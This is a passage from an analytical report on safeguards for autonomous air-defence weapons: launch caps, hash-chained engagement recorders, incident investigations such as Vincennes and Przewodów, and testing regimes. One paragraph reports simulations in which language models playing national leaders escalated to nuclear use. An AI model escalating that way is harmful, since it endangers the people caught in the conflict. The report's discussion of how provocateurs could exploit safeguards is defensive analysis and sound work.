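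### How the breaker can fail

Careless counting can make the cap almost meaningless.

| Flaw | What gets through | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The count restarts on the hour | Four launches at 11:59 and four more at 12:01 | Always count the last 60 minutes |
| Ten batteries each keep their own count | 40 launches an hour | Share one allowance between them |
| A salvo of ten munitions counts as one launch | 40 munitions an hour | Count munitions |
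| There is no longer-term limit | 96 launches a day without tripping the breaker | Add a daily cap, such as eight |

Batteries can share an allowance without a constant link if commanders give out the four permissions in advance, for example two each to the two batteries most likely to need them. A battery that loses its link can then use only the permissions it holds. This also prevents two batteries from checking the count at the same moment, both reading three launches, and both firing.

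If two sensors disagree on 2 per cent of tracks, and each disagreement is independent of the others, a raid of 50 tracks has a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one disagreement. A breaker that tripped on any disagreement would switch off automatic counterstrikes in most large raids. The steps above therefore consider only the track behind the proposed launch. A designer who wants a wider check could trip the breaker after three disagreements, which would happen in about 8 per cent of 50-track raids.

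An enemy can trip the breaker on purpose by blinding one sensor or by using decoys to draw the first four launches. The benefit is limited because the enemy's launchers then face confirmed counterstrikes instead of automatic ones. If the breaker also stopped interceptions, tripping it would be the best opening move in any attack. A five-minute halt in interceptions would outlast the example raid and let all 16 missiles through.

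A provocateur who knows the cap can arrange exactly four wrong strikes and then stop. Keeping the cap secret makes this harder. The breaker's existence can still be public, which gives a rival a reason to treat a short burst of fire that suddenly stops as a possible accident.

A cap can also change how people behave. A commander with one permission left may use it on a doubtful target, fearing that the breaker will have tripped by the time a better one appears. If commanders see the breaker as a guarantee of safety, they may allow automatic counterstrikes in places where they would otherwise require confirmation.

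The reset is the weakest step because, after several false trips, the person responsible may start resetting the breaker without checking why it tripped. Each such reset permits four more launches. The designer can require a written reason for each reset and let only a more senior commander make the second reset in a day. Naming a deputy also helps, but if neither person answers, the breaker should stay tripped.

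Like a munition's time limit, the breaker should run on its own hardware. It should control the launch circuit directly, so that losing power blocks automatic strikes but does not affect interceptors.

### War games and simulations

The most direct evidence on escalation at machine speed comes from a war game at RAND, an American research institute, which Yuna Wong and colleagues describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The designers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause a conflict to escalate at that speed. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all four had autonomous weapons.

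In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong describes a game in which the team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other while nobody cared. The fighting killed people, though the players had not intended it, and "it was a different game after that". This is a reason to set the cap low enough for the breaker to trip while the losses are still only machines.

Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. Commanders might switch off a circuit breaker for the same reason, so only people well above them in the chain of command should have the authority to disable it. Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. If so, a halt is valuable partly because it lets people read those signals.

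The game was exploratory, and its results depend on the scenario and on the designers' assumptions about how the machines would behave. It shows how a spiral could develop, but not how likely one is. It did not compare play with and without a halt.

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a Chinese leader in a Hoover Institution game in autumn 2025. Every group of players insisted that a person approve each shot by the AI system defending their ships. The system still fired on an American vessel and killed some of the people on board. The malfunction was scripted, so the game tested how leaders respond to such an accident, not how often one happens. A cap of four launches would not have prevented that first shot, though a separate lock on the launch circuit might have. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on 2023 crisis games, run as a randomised trial,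 that varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI.

Other researchers have had language models play the leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared such models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. League and Dawson (2026) report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulations in a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. League and Dawson's own models avoided war in two versions of a border crisis but used nuclear weapons in the third, in which the researchers had told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times, so they could not tell whether the instruction caused the change. All these models chose national strategy over several turns, which is a different task from deciding within seconds whether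 to fire back at a launcher.

No published game or simulation appears to have tested a halt on automatic fire. A first test need not be expensive. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs with one model could show whether goals or the format of the game drive escalation. Researchers could run a similar number of simulated border incidents, give one side a circuit breaker in half of them, and include an opponent who knows the breaker's cap and tries to exploit it.

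## Recording engagements so that incidents can be explained

Whoever resets a tripped circuit breaker needs evidence, most of which has to come from the engagement recorder, the weapon's protected log. The recorder can't prevent the first mistaken shot, but if it shows within hours that the supposed attack was false, commanders can correct the error before the next one, and a government that was about to retaliate has a reason not to.

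Suppose a third party repeats a provocation that works every time until somebody recognises it. If investigators have a 20 per cent chance of recognising each one, it works five times on average, and raising that chance to 50 per cent reduces the average to two.

Recording engagements doesn't let more missiles through, as long as the launch circuit never waits for the recorder. If the recorder breaks, the weapon should keep intercepting missiles but stop any automatic counterstrikes, because nobody could check them afterwards.

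### What to record

| Data | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Whether a track came from a real object, interference or a software fault |
| Tracks and classifications, with the sensor behind each | Why the software treated an object as hostile |
| Software version, mode and limits in force | Whether the weapon behaved as its commanders had set it |
| Operator actions, screen contents and voice circuits | What the crew knew and what they told each other |
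| Launch and abort commands, with confirmation of receipt | Who or what fired, and whether an abort arrived |
| Synchronised time | The order of events, and how they fit other records |

Raw data takes up by far the most space. A radar that produces 1 gigabyte a second (an assumed figure) would fill 86 terabytes a day. Fifty tracks, updated once a second at 200 bytes each, need less than 1 gigabyte a day. A recorder can therefore keep tracks, settings and operator actions for months, and hold the last 30 minutes of raw data in a 1.8-terabyte loop that it saves whenever the weapon fires.

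The record of settings has to cover a much longer period than the raw data. The crew that shot down Flight PS752 had misaligned its launcher more than an hour before firing, so a log of the last few minutes would not have included the original mistake. Directive 3000.09 calls for technology that the responsible staff can audit, and they would struggle to audit it after an incident without a long record of its settings.

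Small clock errors can reverse the order of events in a log. If a weapon fires half a second after the operator's command but its clock is one second behind, the combined log will show the shot before the command, which would look like unauthorised automatic fire. Clocks usually get the time from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam, but a good local clock that drifts by one part in a million is off by only about 0.09 seconds after a day.

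### How a hash chain works

The state that owns the log may have made the mistake itself, and it could edit the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte digest whether the input is one line of text or an hour of video. Changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest.

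Each entry's digest depends on the entry itself and on the digest before it:

*D*ₙ = *H*(*D*ₙ₋₁, *E*ₙ)

where *H* is the hash function, *E*ₙ is the new entry and *D*ₙ₋₁ is the previous digest. In practice:

1. The recorder writes "14:03:10, new track" and calculates a digest from that entry and an agreed starting value.
2. It writes "14:03:25, classified as missile" and calculates a second digest from this entry and the first digest.
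3. It writes "14:03:40, operator approves" and calculates a third digest from this entry and the second digest.
4. Every ten seconds, it sends the latest digest to somebody outside the owner's control.

If the owner later changes "missile" to "unknown", the second digest and every digest after it will no longer match. But the owner could recalculate the whole chain in moments, so it offers little protection until an outsider holds one of its digests. If the outsider receives a digest every ten seconds, the owner can rewrite at most the last ten seconds without being caught. The digests add up to only about 276 kilobytes a day. If the link to the outsider fails, the period that the owner can rewrite undetected grows until the link returns.

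A matching digest proves that nobody has changed the record since the outsider received the digest, but the record may have been false from the start. If the Patriot unit that fired at a false missile track in 2003 had kept a hash chain, the chain would have preserved that false track. A government that staged an incident could also enter a prepared false account into its own recorder as events unfolded. To detect either problem, investigators have to compare the log with data from somebody else's sensors.

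### The glass box proposal

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Gubrud and Altmann sketched a way to seal engagement records without revealing their contents. They wanted a treaty banning most autonomous weapons, and needed a way to check that a person had ordered each attack. Much as the NSCAI later did, they thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software had no autonomous option, so they proposed checking individual engagements afterwards.

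The operator's console would save what the operator saw, the commands given and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It would also save codes from physical keys that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", named because its hardware and software would be open to inspection, would store only a digest of the record and the time of the command. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the digests on periodic visits.

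A second glass box, on the weapon, would detect the shot and log its time with a digest of the weapon's own data. It would also receive the console's digest and time. If the command came before the shot and the weapon's box held the correct digest from the console, this would be evidence that the weapon had been in contact with that console. In a dispute, the state would produce its record and the organisation would check it against the digest.

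Anyone who obtained the organisation's database could work out when the weapons had fired and how often, because each digest comes with a time stamp. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore not quite right that a leak would reveal only "strings of gibberish".

They also want a state to be able to reveal only selected details. A single digest of the whole record doesn't allow this, since an inquiry needs the whole record to recalculate it. The recorder would have to make a separate digest for each part, such as the altitude readings, and then one digest of the list of digests. The state could then release the altitudes and give only digests for the rest. The recorder would also have to mix a secret random number into each part before making its digest. Otherwise, an inquiry could discover a withheld setting with three possible values by calculating the digest of each value and seeing which one matches.

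The sealed record covers only a short period before the command, which is the larger gap for provoked engagements. A person who approved fire on a false track would pass the check, and the cause of the false track might lie outside the record. A continuous hash chain would cover the earlier period. It would also depend less on the box resisting tampering between inspections, because outsiders would receive digests every few seconds.

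In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann also propose routine inspections of the places where states build, test and store such weapons, and they rely on national intelligence to detect large violations. They presented the glass box as an early idea, and no state appears to have adopted it. Two rivals could still use the method without a treaty ban if they agreed on someone to hold the digests.

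### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the radar tracks and many of the operators' actions on magnetic tape.

According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. The only transponder reply linked to its track on the tapes was a civilian one. Witnesses on another American ship, USS Sides, also saw it climb.

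Nine and a half hours after the shooting, the Vincennes still reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. Several of the crew remembered the same figure. The investigators found that the airliner passed through that height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Without the tapes, it would have been hard to dispute an account that several witnesses shared.

The log of operator actions helped explain why the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14. The sailor responsible for identification had selected the airliner on his console as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. He left it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time, his equipment stayed set to receive transponder replies from near the airport, although the airliner had flown on. A reply from a military aircraft on the ground could therefore have appeared to come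 from the airliner.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The 1988 investigation suggested that one operator, under stress and sure he was tracking an F-14, had unconsciously distorted what his screen showed. He might also have read out ranges that others took for altitudes. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* instead attributes the reports to a reused track number. The computer first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched it to 4131 and gave 4474 to an American Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

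The 1988 report found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that doesn't rule out confusion over 4474. The report's timeline gives the newer account some support. About two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator briefly selected 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. The timeline doesn't show whether that aircraft was descending.

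The investigators depended largely on testimony for what people had told each other inside the ship. They also couldn't extract data from the display system, so they never established what the captain and his two senior officers had done at their consoles. Designers should therefore make the system record voice circuits, every change of track number and the contents of the commanders' screens.

Analysis of the tapes took only a few days, but the evidence reached the public slowly. The tapes left the ship on 5 July, and analysts sent their first results on 8 July. A week later, the Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End* still treated whether the airliner had been descending as an open question. The Pentagon released its findings about seven weeks after the shooting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

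Senior officers who had the same data still disagreed about what it meant. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was, and argued that Iran was mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

### Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two men at a grain dryer in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Poland belongs to NATO, so a Russian strike there could have widened the war.

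| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2022, about 3:40 p.m. | The missile explodes |
| That evening | President Zelensky of Ukraine blames Russia, which denies it |
| 16 November | NATO says it was probably a Ukrainian interceptor |
| 17 November | Zelensky says he does not know what happened |
| September 2023 | Polish experts attribute the missile to Ukrainian air defence |
| 2024 | Polish prosecutors suspend their investigation |
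| October 2026 | Ukraine has still not answered their requests for help |

The suspicion of a Russian strike lasted less than a day. BBC News (2022) was summarising NATO's assessment at 12:24 GMT on 16 November, less than 22 hours after the explosion. NATO (2022) stated that it had no indication of a deliberate attack and that Ukraine had probably fired the missile at Russian cruise missiles, but that Russia bore ultimate responsibility because of the war. The statement included no sensor data, so outsiders had to take the assessment on trust.

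The physical evidence supports NATO's account. Investigators found fragments of an S-300, a Soviet-designed air-defence missile that both Russia and Ukraine use, so the type alone did not show who had fired it. But according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Polish investigators say Ukrainian air defence missile fell in Przewodów* (2023), the missile could fly no more than 90 km, while Belarus was 150 km away and Russia was farther still. The Kyiv Independent reports that, according to the investigators, Ukraine had fired two of these missiles, one of which hit its target while the other strayed into Poland and failed to self-destruct.

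Nobody has publicly explained why the missile strayed or why it failed to self-destruct. A log from the Ukrainian battery could show what the missile was tracking, when the battery lost contact with it and whether anyone sent an abort command. Polish prosecutors have repeatedly asked Ukraine for legal assistance without getting a reply, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Śledztwo w sprawie rakiety, która zabiła dwóch Polaków* (2026). Kyiv denied that its missile was responsible and has never officially accepted Poland's finding that it was. Zbigniew Ziobro, Poland's justice minister at the time, told Interfax-Ukraine that he thought the refusal to cooperate was a high-level political decision.

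Poland withheld evidence too. Its experts' opinion is classified. Ukrainian representatives could visit the site and look at the wreckage, but prosecutors would not give them a formal role in the investigation.

In 2025 Andrzej Duda, who was president of Poland when the missile landed, said he had seen Ukrainian pressure to call it Russian as an attempt to draw Poland into the war. Zelensky may have believed what he said, and there is no evidence that Ukraine fired at Poland on purpose. But an accident can draw a country into war, just as a catalytic provocation can, if someone blames the wrong country and others believe it. Having a reliable record available quickly leaves less time for a mistaken accusation to have that effect.

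Wreckage can identify a weapon quickly, but it rarely shows why a missile came down where it did. To learn that, investigators usually need data from whoever fired it. After Russia fired an estimated 72 Kh-101 cruise missiles at Ukraine on the night of 19–20 November 2026, Poland at first counted two fallen missiles and probably a drone on its territory, according to *Russian missiles that fell in Poland were only weeks old* (Vivdych, 2026). *Sprawa trzech rosyjskich rakiet w prokuraturze w Lublinie* (Nasz Dziennik, 2026) reports that by 23 November prosecutors had identified Kh-101 remains at all three crash sites but were still asking experts about the missiles' navigation systems.

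### Secrecy, capture and disbelief

A full engagement record would be valuable to an enemy or a provocateur because it would show how far away the radar detects different targets, what the software overlooks and how much evidence it needs before firing.

Encryption protects most of this record if the enemy captures the battery. The recorder can encrypt each entry with a public key, while headquarters keeps the private key needed to read it. Neither the battery nor anyone who seizes it can then decrypt the log. An enemy could still destroy the log, and the lodged digests can't restore it, so the battery has to send copies of at least its tracks and commands elsewhere.

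Releasing part of a record is safer than releasing all of it. The published Vincennes report leaves out most of the rules of engagement and the range scales of the ship's displays, but it gives the airliner's height at frequent intervals, which is enough to show that the airliner had been climbing. Publishing those heights revealed little about the radar because the flight was already public knowledge.

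A rival may refuse to believe even a complete record. A digest of Russia's radar data, lodged on the evening the Il-20 was shot down, would have shown whether anyone altered the data in the five days before Russia released it. It would not have shown what each side's aircraft had done, and Israel could still have accused Russia of publishing only the parts that suited it. Separate digests for each part of the data would at least have shown how much Russia held back.

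### Bilateral release or an outside investigator

The two sides can use their records most quickly by exchanging extracts directly. They could agree in advance on a short list of data, such as the disputed track's times, positions and heights, and name duty officers to send it within two hours. Suppose one side's log shows a missile rising from the other's territory at 14:03, but the other side's radar record shows no launch. Either somebody deceived the first side's sensors or the second side is hiding something. Data from a civilian or neighbouring radar may show which is true before either government has to decide on a counterstrike.

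Direct exchange depends on both sides wanting to know what happened. India was slow to admit the BrahMos accident, although it had strong reasons to avoid a war. A state that has just killed another country's citizens may also fear that its log will be used against it in court.

An outside investigator is slower but can examine both complete logs without showing either side the other's secrets. At Przewodów, such an investigator could have received Ukraine's launch data and Poland's classified expert opinion. Allies and the public are also more likely to trust a finding from someone who didn't fire the missile. But the investigator can examine only what the states give access to, as Canada's team found with Flight PS752.

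Cooperation can improve without an outside body. Gazeta.pl's *Rosyjska rakieta spadła na Lubelszczyźnie* reports that a Ukrainian specialist helped prosecutors investigate another Russian missile that fell in eastern Poland. That case was easier because Ukraine had nothing to lose from the findings.

Two rivals can use both methods, with the direct exchange in the first hours, when it could still prevent retaliation, and an investigator determining the cause later. The investigator's organisation should hold the digests from the start, because a digest lodged after an incident can't show whether the record was altered before then. It should also have a written right to see the full logs within a set number of days, so that it doesn't have to negotiate access while the two governments are blaming each other.

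## Combining and testing the safeguards

Safeguards that work well separately can interfere with each other, because they use the same few seconds and often the same information. Suppose an air-defence site 20 km inside a border has the four fire channels of the example raid. It also has its own radar, a second radar 50 km away and an infrared camera on the border that can identify a cruise missile at 10 km. The site's radar detects missiles 30 km out, which is 10 km beyond the border, so the camera can identify them at about the same moment.

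Interception is automatic once two of the three sensors agree. The check takes 10 seconds, and the crew can veto any shot. A counterstrike needs a named commander's approval after a 10-minute hold, and the site may launch at most four strike munitions an hour. Here the cap applies even to launches the commander has approved, so a deceived commander would need a more senior officer's agreement to launch a fifth munition within the hour.

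### A raid, a stray drone and a staged attack

In the example raid, the defence has 12 seconds to spare before it loses a firing cycle, so the 10-second check doesn't reduce the number of shots. With the check, an average of 0.8 missiles get through instead of 0.7, because the three sensors occasionally fail to produce two detections. But the margin is only two seconds. If a slow data link stretched the check to 13 seconds, 3.2 missiles would get through, so the designer has to specify the check's maximum acceptable time, not its average.

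A ban on interceptions beyond the border has a much larger effect, raising the average to 9.6. The delay from the check then no longer matters, since the site could spend 72 seconds on checks without losing another shot. If the neighbour agreed to interceptions up to 12 km beyond the border, the site would have all 20 shots again, because the check would finish just before the missiles reached the new line.

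The second case is a lone drone that crosses the border at 50 metres per second. The radar detects it 20 km from the site, which leaves 360 seconds. Under the 10-second rule, the site would open fire with 350 seconds left, before anybody could learn whether the drone was armed or had lost its control link. Firing that early gains almost nothing, because after waiting 300 seconds the site still has time for three successive shots, and the drone gets through less than 1 per cent of the time. After 340 seconds the site has time for only one shot, and the drone gets through 20 per cent of the time.

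Five minutes is long enough to phone the neighbour's air-defence centre and confirm by camera that nobody is aboard the aircraft. If the neighbour doesn't answer, the site can fire, because destroying a small unmanned aircraft usually does little harm. The shelter alarm should sound at the first detection. The border ban doesn't delay firing in this case, because the drone passes the buffered line after 94 seconds.

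In the third case, a third party secretly fires four cruise missiles from the neighbour's territory. All the sensor readings are correct, and the site should intercept the missiles. Even after a 72-second wait, fewer than 0.1 missiles would get through on average. But the sensors can't show who fired them, and the missiles' course may lead back to an army base.

That leaves the ten-minute hold and the commander to prevent a wrong counterstrike. Suppose that the hold produces evidence clearing the neighbour in half of such attacks, and that without this evidence the commander refuses to strike 40 per cent of the time. The chance of a wrong counterstrike is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. An automatic counterstrike would have been wrong every time, but 30 per cent is still far too high for a peaceful border. Adding a fourth sensor would not change this figure. If an agreement to exchange radar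 records allowed the neighbour to be cleared in 80 per cent of cases, the chance would fall to 12 per cent.

The hold has no drawback if the target is a base, which can't move. But a launcher driving at 10 metres per second could be anywhere within about 113 square kilometres by the time the hold ends. Tan describes a similar difficulty, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, the Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At this site, the commander's approval should cover one target in one place and lapse if the target moves.

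### The safeguards compared

The table shows the average number of leakers in the full raid when the site uses each safeguard alone.

| Safeguard | Seconds before firing | Average leakers | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 | Nothing | |
| Two of three sensors agree | 10 | 0.8 | A fault or deception in one sensor | A common cause misleads two |
| Crew veto | 0 | 0.7 | Mistakes the crew notices in time | Tracks outnumber the crew |
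| Confirmation by one operator | 8 per missile | 5.5 | Mistakes that outside information reveals | The operator approves everything |
| Hold-fire window set for a lone missile | 72 | 9.6 | Shots at aircraft that turn away or reply late | Nothing useful arrives |
| Border ban | 59 | 9.6 | Shots at false tracks over the neighbour | Attackers launch from behind the line |
| Border ban with an agreed 12 km strip | 11 | 0.7 | Shots at false tracks beyond the strip | The neighbour suspends permission |
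| Abort in flight | 0 | 0.7 (1.1 after one mistaken abort) | Mistakes that come to light after launch | The interceptor arrives first, or jamming blocks the command |
| Ten-minute counterstrike hold | 0 for interception | 0.7 | Retaliation against the wrong party | No evidence arrives, or the launcher escapes |
| Launch cap | 0 for interception | 0.7 | Wrong strikes after the fourth | Somebody resets it without checking |
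| Engagement recorder | 0 | 0.7 | Repeats of the same mistake | The other side disbelieves the record |

The hold-fire window and the border ban block fire during the same seconds, so together they still let through 9.6 leakers. A designer therefore can't add up the leakers from each safeguard to get the combined number. The safeguards' protection doesn't simply add up either, because a commander who looks at the same radar picture as the software may repeat its mistake.

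### Switching from peacetime to raid settings

The site needs two settings because a stray drone requires a long wait and a raid requires a short one. In peacetime, the site observes the border ban and holds fire on a lone track until the latest safe firing time. The ban adds no delay against a lone cruise missile, because the missile crosses the buffered line before the 72-second wait ends. In a raid, the site uses the 10-second check and the agreed strip. If a raid arrived while the peacetime setting was still on, 9.6 missiles would get through.

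A provocateur will try to trigger the switch to raid settings, because it relaxes several safeguards at once. He may not need to deceive a sensor, because eight cheap but real drones could be enough to put the whole site into raid settings. The next airliner with a failed transponder would then get 10 seconds of scrutiny instead of 72.

Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode for being "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". The remedy is to relax the rules only for the kind of track in the raid, so that during a raid of eight drones the rules stay just as strict for anything that flies like an aircraft.

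The peacetime limits also need a technical lock, because an order can remove a restraint based only on doctrine and policy in seconds. According to Tan, some weapons could already operate without an operator, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. One maker marketed its attack drones as needing only supervision, while its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target.

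These are the main choices for who may switch the site to raid settings, with assumed times:

| Who switches | On what evidence | Time | Leakers in the full raid | What a provocateur must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Eight tracks on any one sensor | At once | 0.8 | Mislead one sensor |
| Software | Eight similar tracks, each confirmed by two sensors | 10 s | 0.8 | Mislead two sensors, or launch eight real objects |
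| Battery crew | What their screens show | 20 s | 3.2 | Alarm one crew |
| Regional commander, during the raid | Other radars and flight plans | 60 s | 9.6 | Mislead or overload a headquarters |
| Regional commander in advance, then software | An outside warning, then eight similar confirmed tracks | 10 s | 0.8 with permission, 9.6 without | Wait for a day when permission is in force, then do the same as in the second row |

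The last rule looks best for this site. If the commander gives permission before nine raids in ten, an average of 1.7 missiles get through. Letting the crew switch without permission lowers this to about 1.0, but a false alarm on a quiet day could then lead to a wrong shot. The rule works better on quiet days than on tense ones, because a provocateur can wait for a crisis.

Raid settings should lapse 30 minutes after the last confirmed track. With ten raids a year, the site would then spend about five hours a year in these settings after raids had ended, compared with 240 hours if crews left them on for a day each time. An attacker could hold back a second wave until the settings lapsed, but the software would restore them within 10 seconds if the commander's permission was still in force. That permission should also expire, for example after 12 hours, unless the commander renews it and gives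 a new reason. Both time limits are safe because they end the riskier setting, unlike a timer on the circuit breaker.

Commanders also respond to what their superiors make them write down. In his November memo, according to Vincent, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a task force. The memo covers approvals, not individual shots, and recent drone flights over American bases explain the worry about inaction. But officials who must justify every refusal and no approvals will tend to approve requests. For the border site, commanders should also record the risk of acting.

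### Replays, injected faults and an opposing team

Before the site enters service, testers should replay past incidents through its software. These could include a descending jet with a dead transponder, like the Tornado; a false missile track, like the one Hawley describes before the F/A-18 was lost; and a misaligned launcher, as near Tehran in 2020. The site passes these tests if it holds fire. The replays must also include real attacks, like the one on the Stark, because a site that never fired would pass all the others. Developers will have studied the famous cases, so testers should alter the details and keep some cases secret.

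The crew should take part in tests at their real screens, early enough for designers to change them. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traces several military accidents to development processes that brought operators in too late. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that developed the Aegis system in the 1970s, wanted its display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Managers objected that the screen had little room and the radar might not measure this reliably, and Jaffe's supervisor said the Navy hadn't asked for it. Crews had to compare altitude readings themselves, and the crew of the Vincennes later reported a climbing airliner as descending. That error has other explanations, but a replay with a busy crew could have exposed the display's weakness years earlier.

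In fault injection, testers deliberately cause failures, such as cutting a link, freezing a sensor or setting a clock wrong, and see how the site responds. They also have to test faults in combination. According to Ding, the stray test data that caused the false alarm of November 1979 coincided with a momentary circuit failure at a ground station. Forty possible faults make 780 pairs, few enough to run them all in a simulator, and 9,880 groups of three. The 1979 alarm is also a reason to keep test equipment physically disconnected from live launchers.

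Some faults appear only after a system has run for a long time. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, because its tracking had become imprecise after a long period of continuous use. Specialists had already written a correction but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Testers should therefore run the site continuously for longer than anyone plans to.

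Changes of setting need their own tests. In 2003, an officer ordered Patriot launchers moved from standby to ready, and the change fired a missile the officer had not intended to launch. Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, changes to a system's "state transition matrix", which describes how it can move from one operating state to another, may require new operational tests of the whole system. The border site has three sensors that work or fail, two settings, a link that works or fails, three possible border rules (ban, strip or no limit) and a breaker that has or hasn't tripped. That makes 192 states and 1,536 ways to change one thing at a time, all of which a simulator can try.

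The hardest test uses an opposing team with time, money and a goal, such as making the site fire at something harmless or switch to raid settings. The team must be free to choose when to act and to learn from failed attempts. Official tests have often not allowed this. Ding cites a 1988 report on trials of Aegis by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Threats came only from a predictable area, and crews knew one was coming when aircraft left the test range. Crews could "deduce the general direction, timing, and type of the test threats". GAO had finished its interviews before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so hindsight didn't shape the answers.

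More recent trials have had similar limits. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, describes an Army campaign that connected one new air-defence radar to a single control centre and four simulated Patriot launchers. The testing was almost entirely simulated, and DOT&E calls the four days of live flying "uncontested". That may be enough for an early look at a radar, but it can't show how the system would behave against an opponent.

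The opposing team should report what it took to succeed, not a score. A site that a team fooled within a week using public information isn't ready. One that resisted for six months, until the team obtained its software, is much safer, though a better team might have needed less. Such reports would be the most direct answer to the question Gallego asked Hegseth in June about how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption against manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm".

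### The rule of three

Suppose the site completes *n* independent trials without a wrong engagement. If its true rate of wrong engagements were *r*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The largest rate that still has a 5 per cent chance of producing it is about

*r* = 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no wrong engagement in 3,000 trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If there was one wrong engagement, they need about 4,740 trials to say the same.

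Whether a rate of 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends on how many chances the weapon has to make a wrong engagement. The Defense Science Board's 2005 report on Patriot noted that 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 Patriot units could have produced millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If every unit observed every flight once, there were 2.46 million observations, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have meant 2,460 wrong engagements. Patriot's two wrong engagements correspond to a rate of about one in 1.2 million, and 3,000 trials would have had a 0.2 per cent chance of revealing a fault that rare. To support a rate below one in 1.2 million, testers would need about 3.7 million trials without a wrong engagement.

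Only simulation can supply that many trials. DOT&E acknowledges in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing of every combat scenario "is simply not feasible", but insists that testers keep checking simulations against physical tests. Without those checks, one mistake in the model could affect all 3.7 million trials. The trials must also be independent. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each with trivial changes, the result is closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the rule then supports only the claim that the rate is below 10 per cent.

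None of this constrains a thinking adversary, who can choose the situation. If one situation in 10,000 always fools the site, 3,000 random trials have a 74 per cent chance of missing it, and 30,000 trials have a 5 per cent chance. An adversary may also build a situation that ordinary traffic never produces, which no number of random trials would include. Random trials are therefore the right evidence about accidents, but the designer has to rely mainly on the opposing team to test for provocation.

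### Signs of decay in service

A site that passes every test can still become unsafe later, as people change how they use it. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. According to Hawley, success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the Army complacent, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and it came to rely on automatic mode and cut training. Hawley warned of the danger in an unpublished paper in 1992. A technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in 2003. This account of Hawley's foresight is his own, but designers should still watch for a reserve mode becoming routine.

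| Sign | What to measure at the border site | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Routine overrides | Vetoes and breaker resets without a written reason | At the first one |
| Raid settings left on | Hours in raid settings with no confirmed track | Whenever the 30-minute lapse fails |
| Ignored alarms | Share of unannounced test alarms that the crew acts on | Below 95 per cent |
| Untested software | Whether the running version matches the tested one | At any difference |

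The recorder can collect most of this without extra work for the crew. It can compare software versions by calculating a digest of the running program and checking it against the digest of the version that testers approved.

It takes longer to find out whether the crew still examines tracks before accepting them. Testers can insert harmless false tracks while another battery covers the area and the site's launchers are disconnected. If they run this test once a week and the crew catches half of the false tracks, a year of results gives the catch rate to within about 14 percentage points. Daily tests narrow this to about five. Fatigue is harder to detect, and DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to measure operators' workload and frustration.

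Software changes need the most outside scrutiny. Directive 3000.09 requires suitable testing after each one to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. It also requires continued monitoring for changes in how and where people use the weapon. The Defense Science Board (2024) went further and called for testing to extend beyond the years when the Pentagon is buying a weapon.

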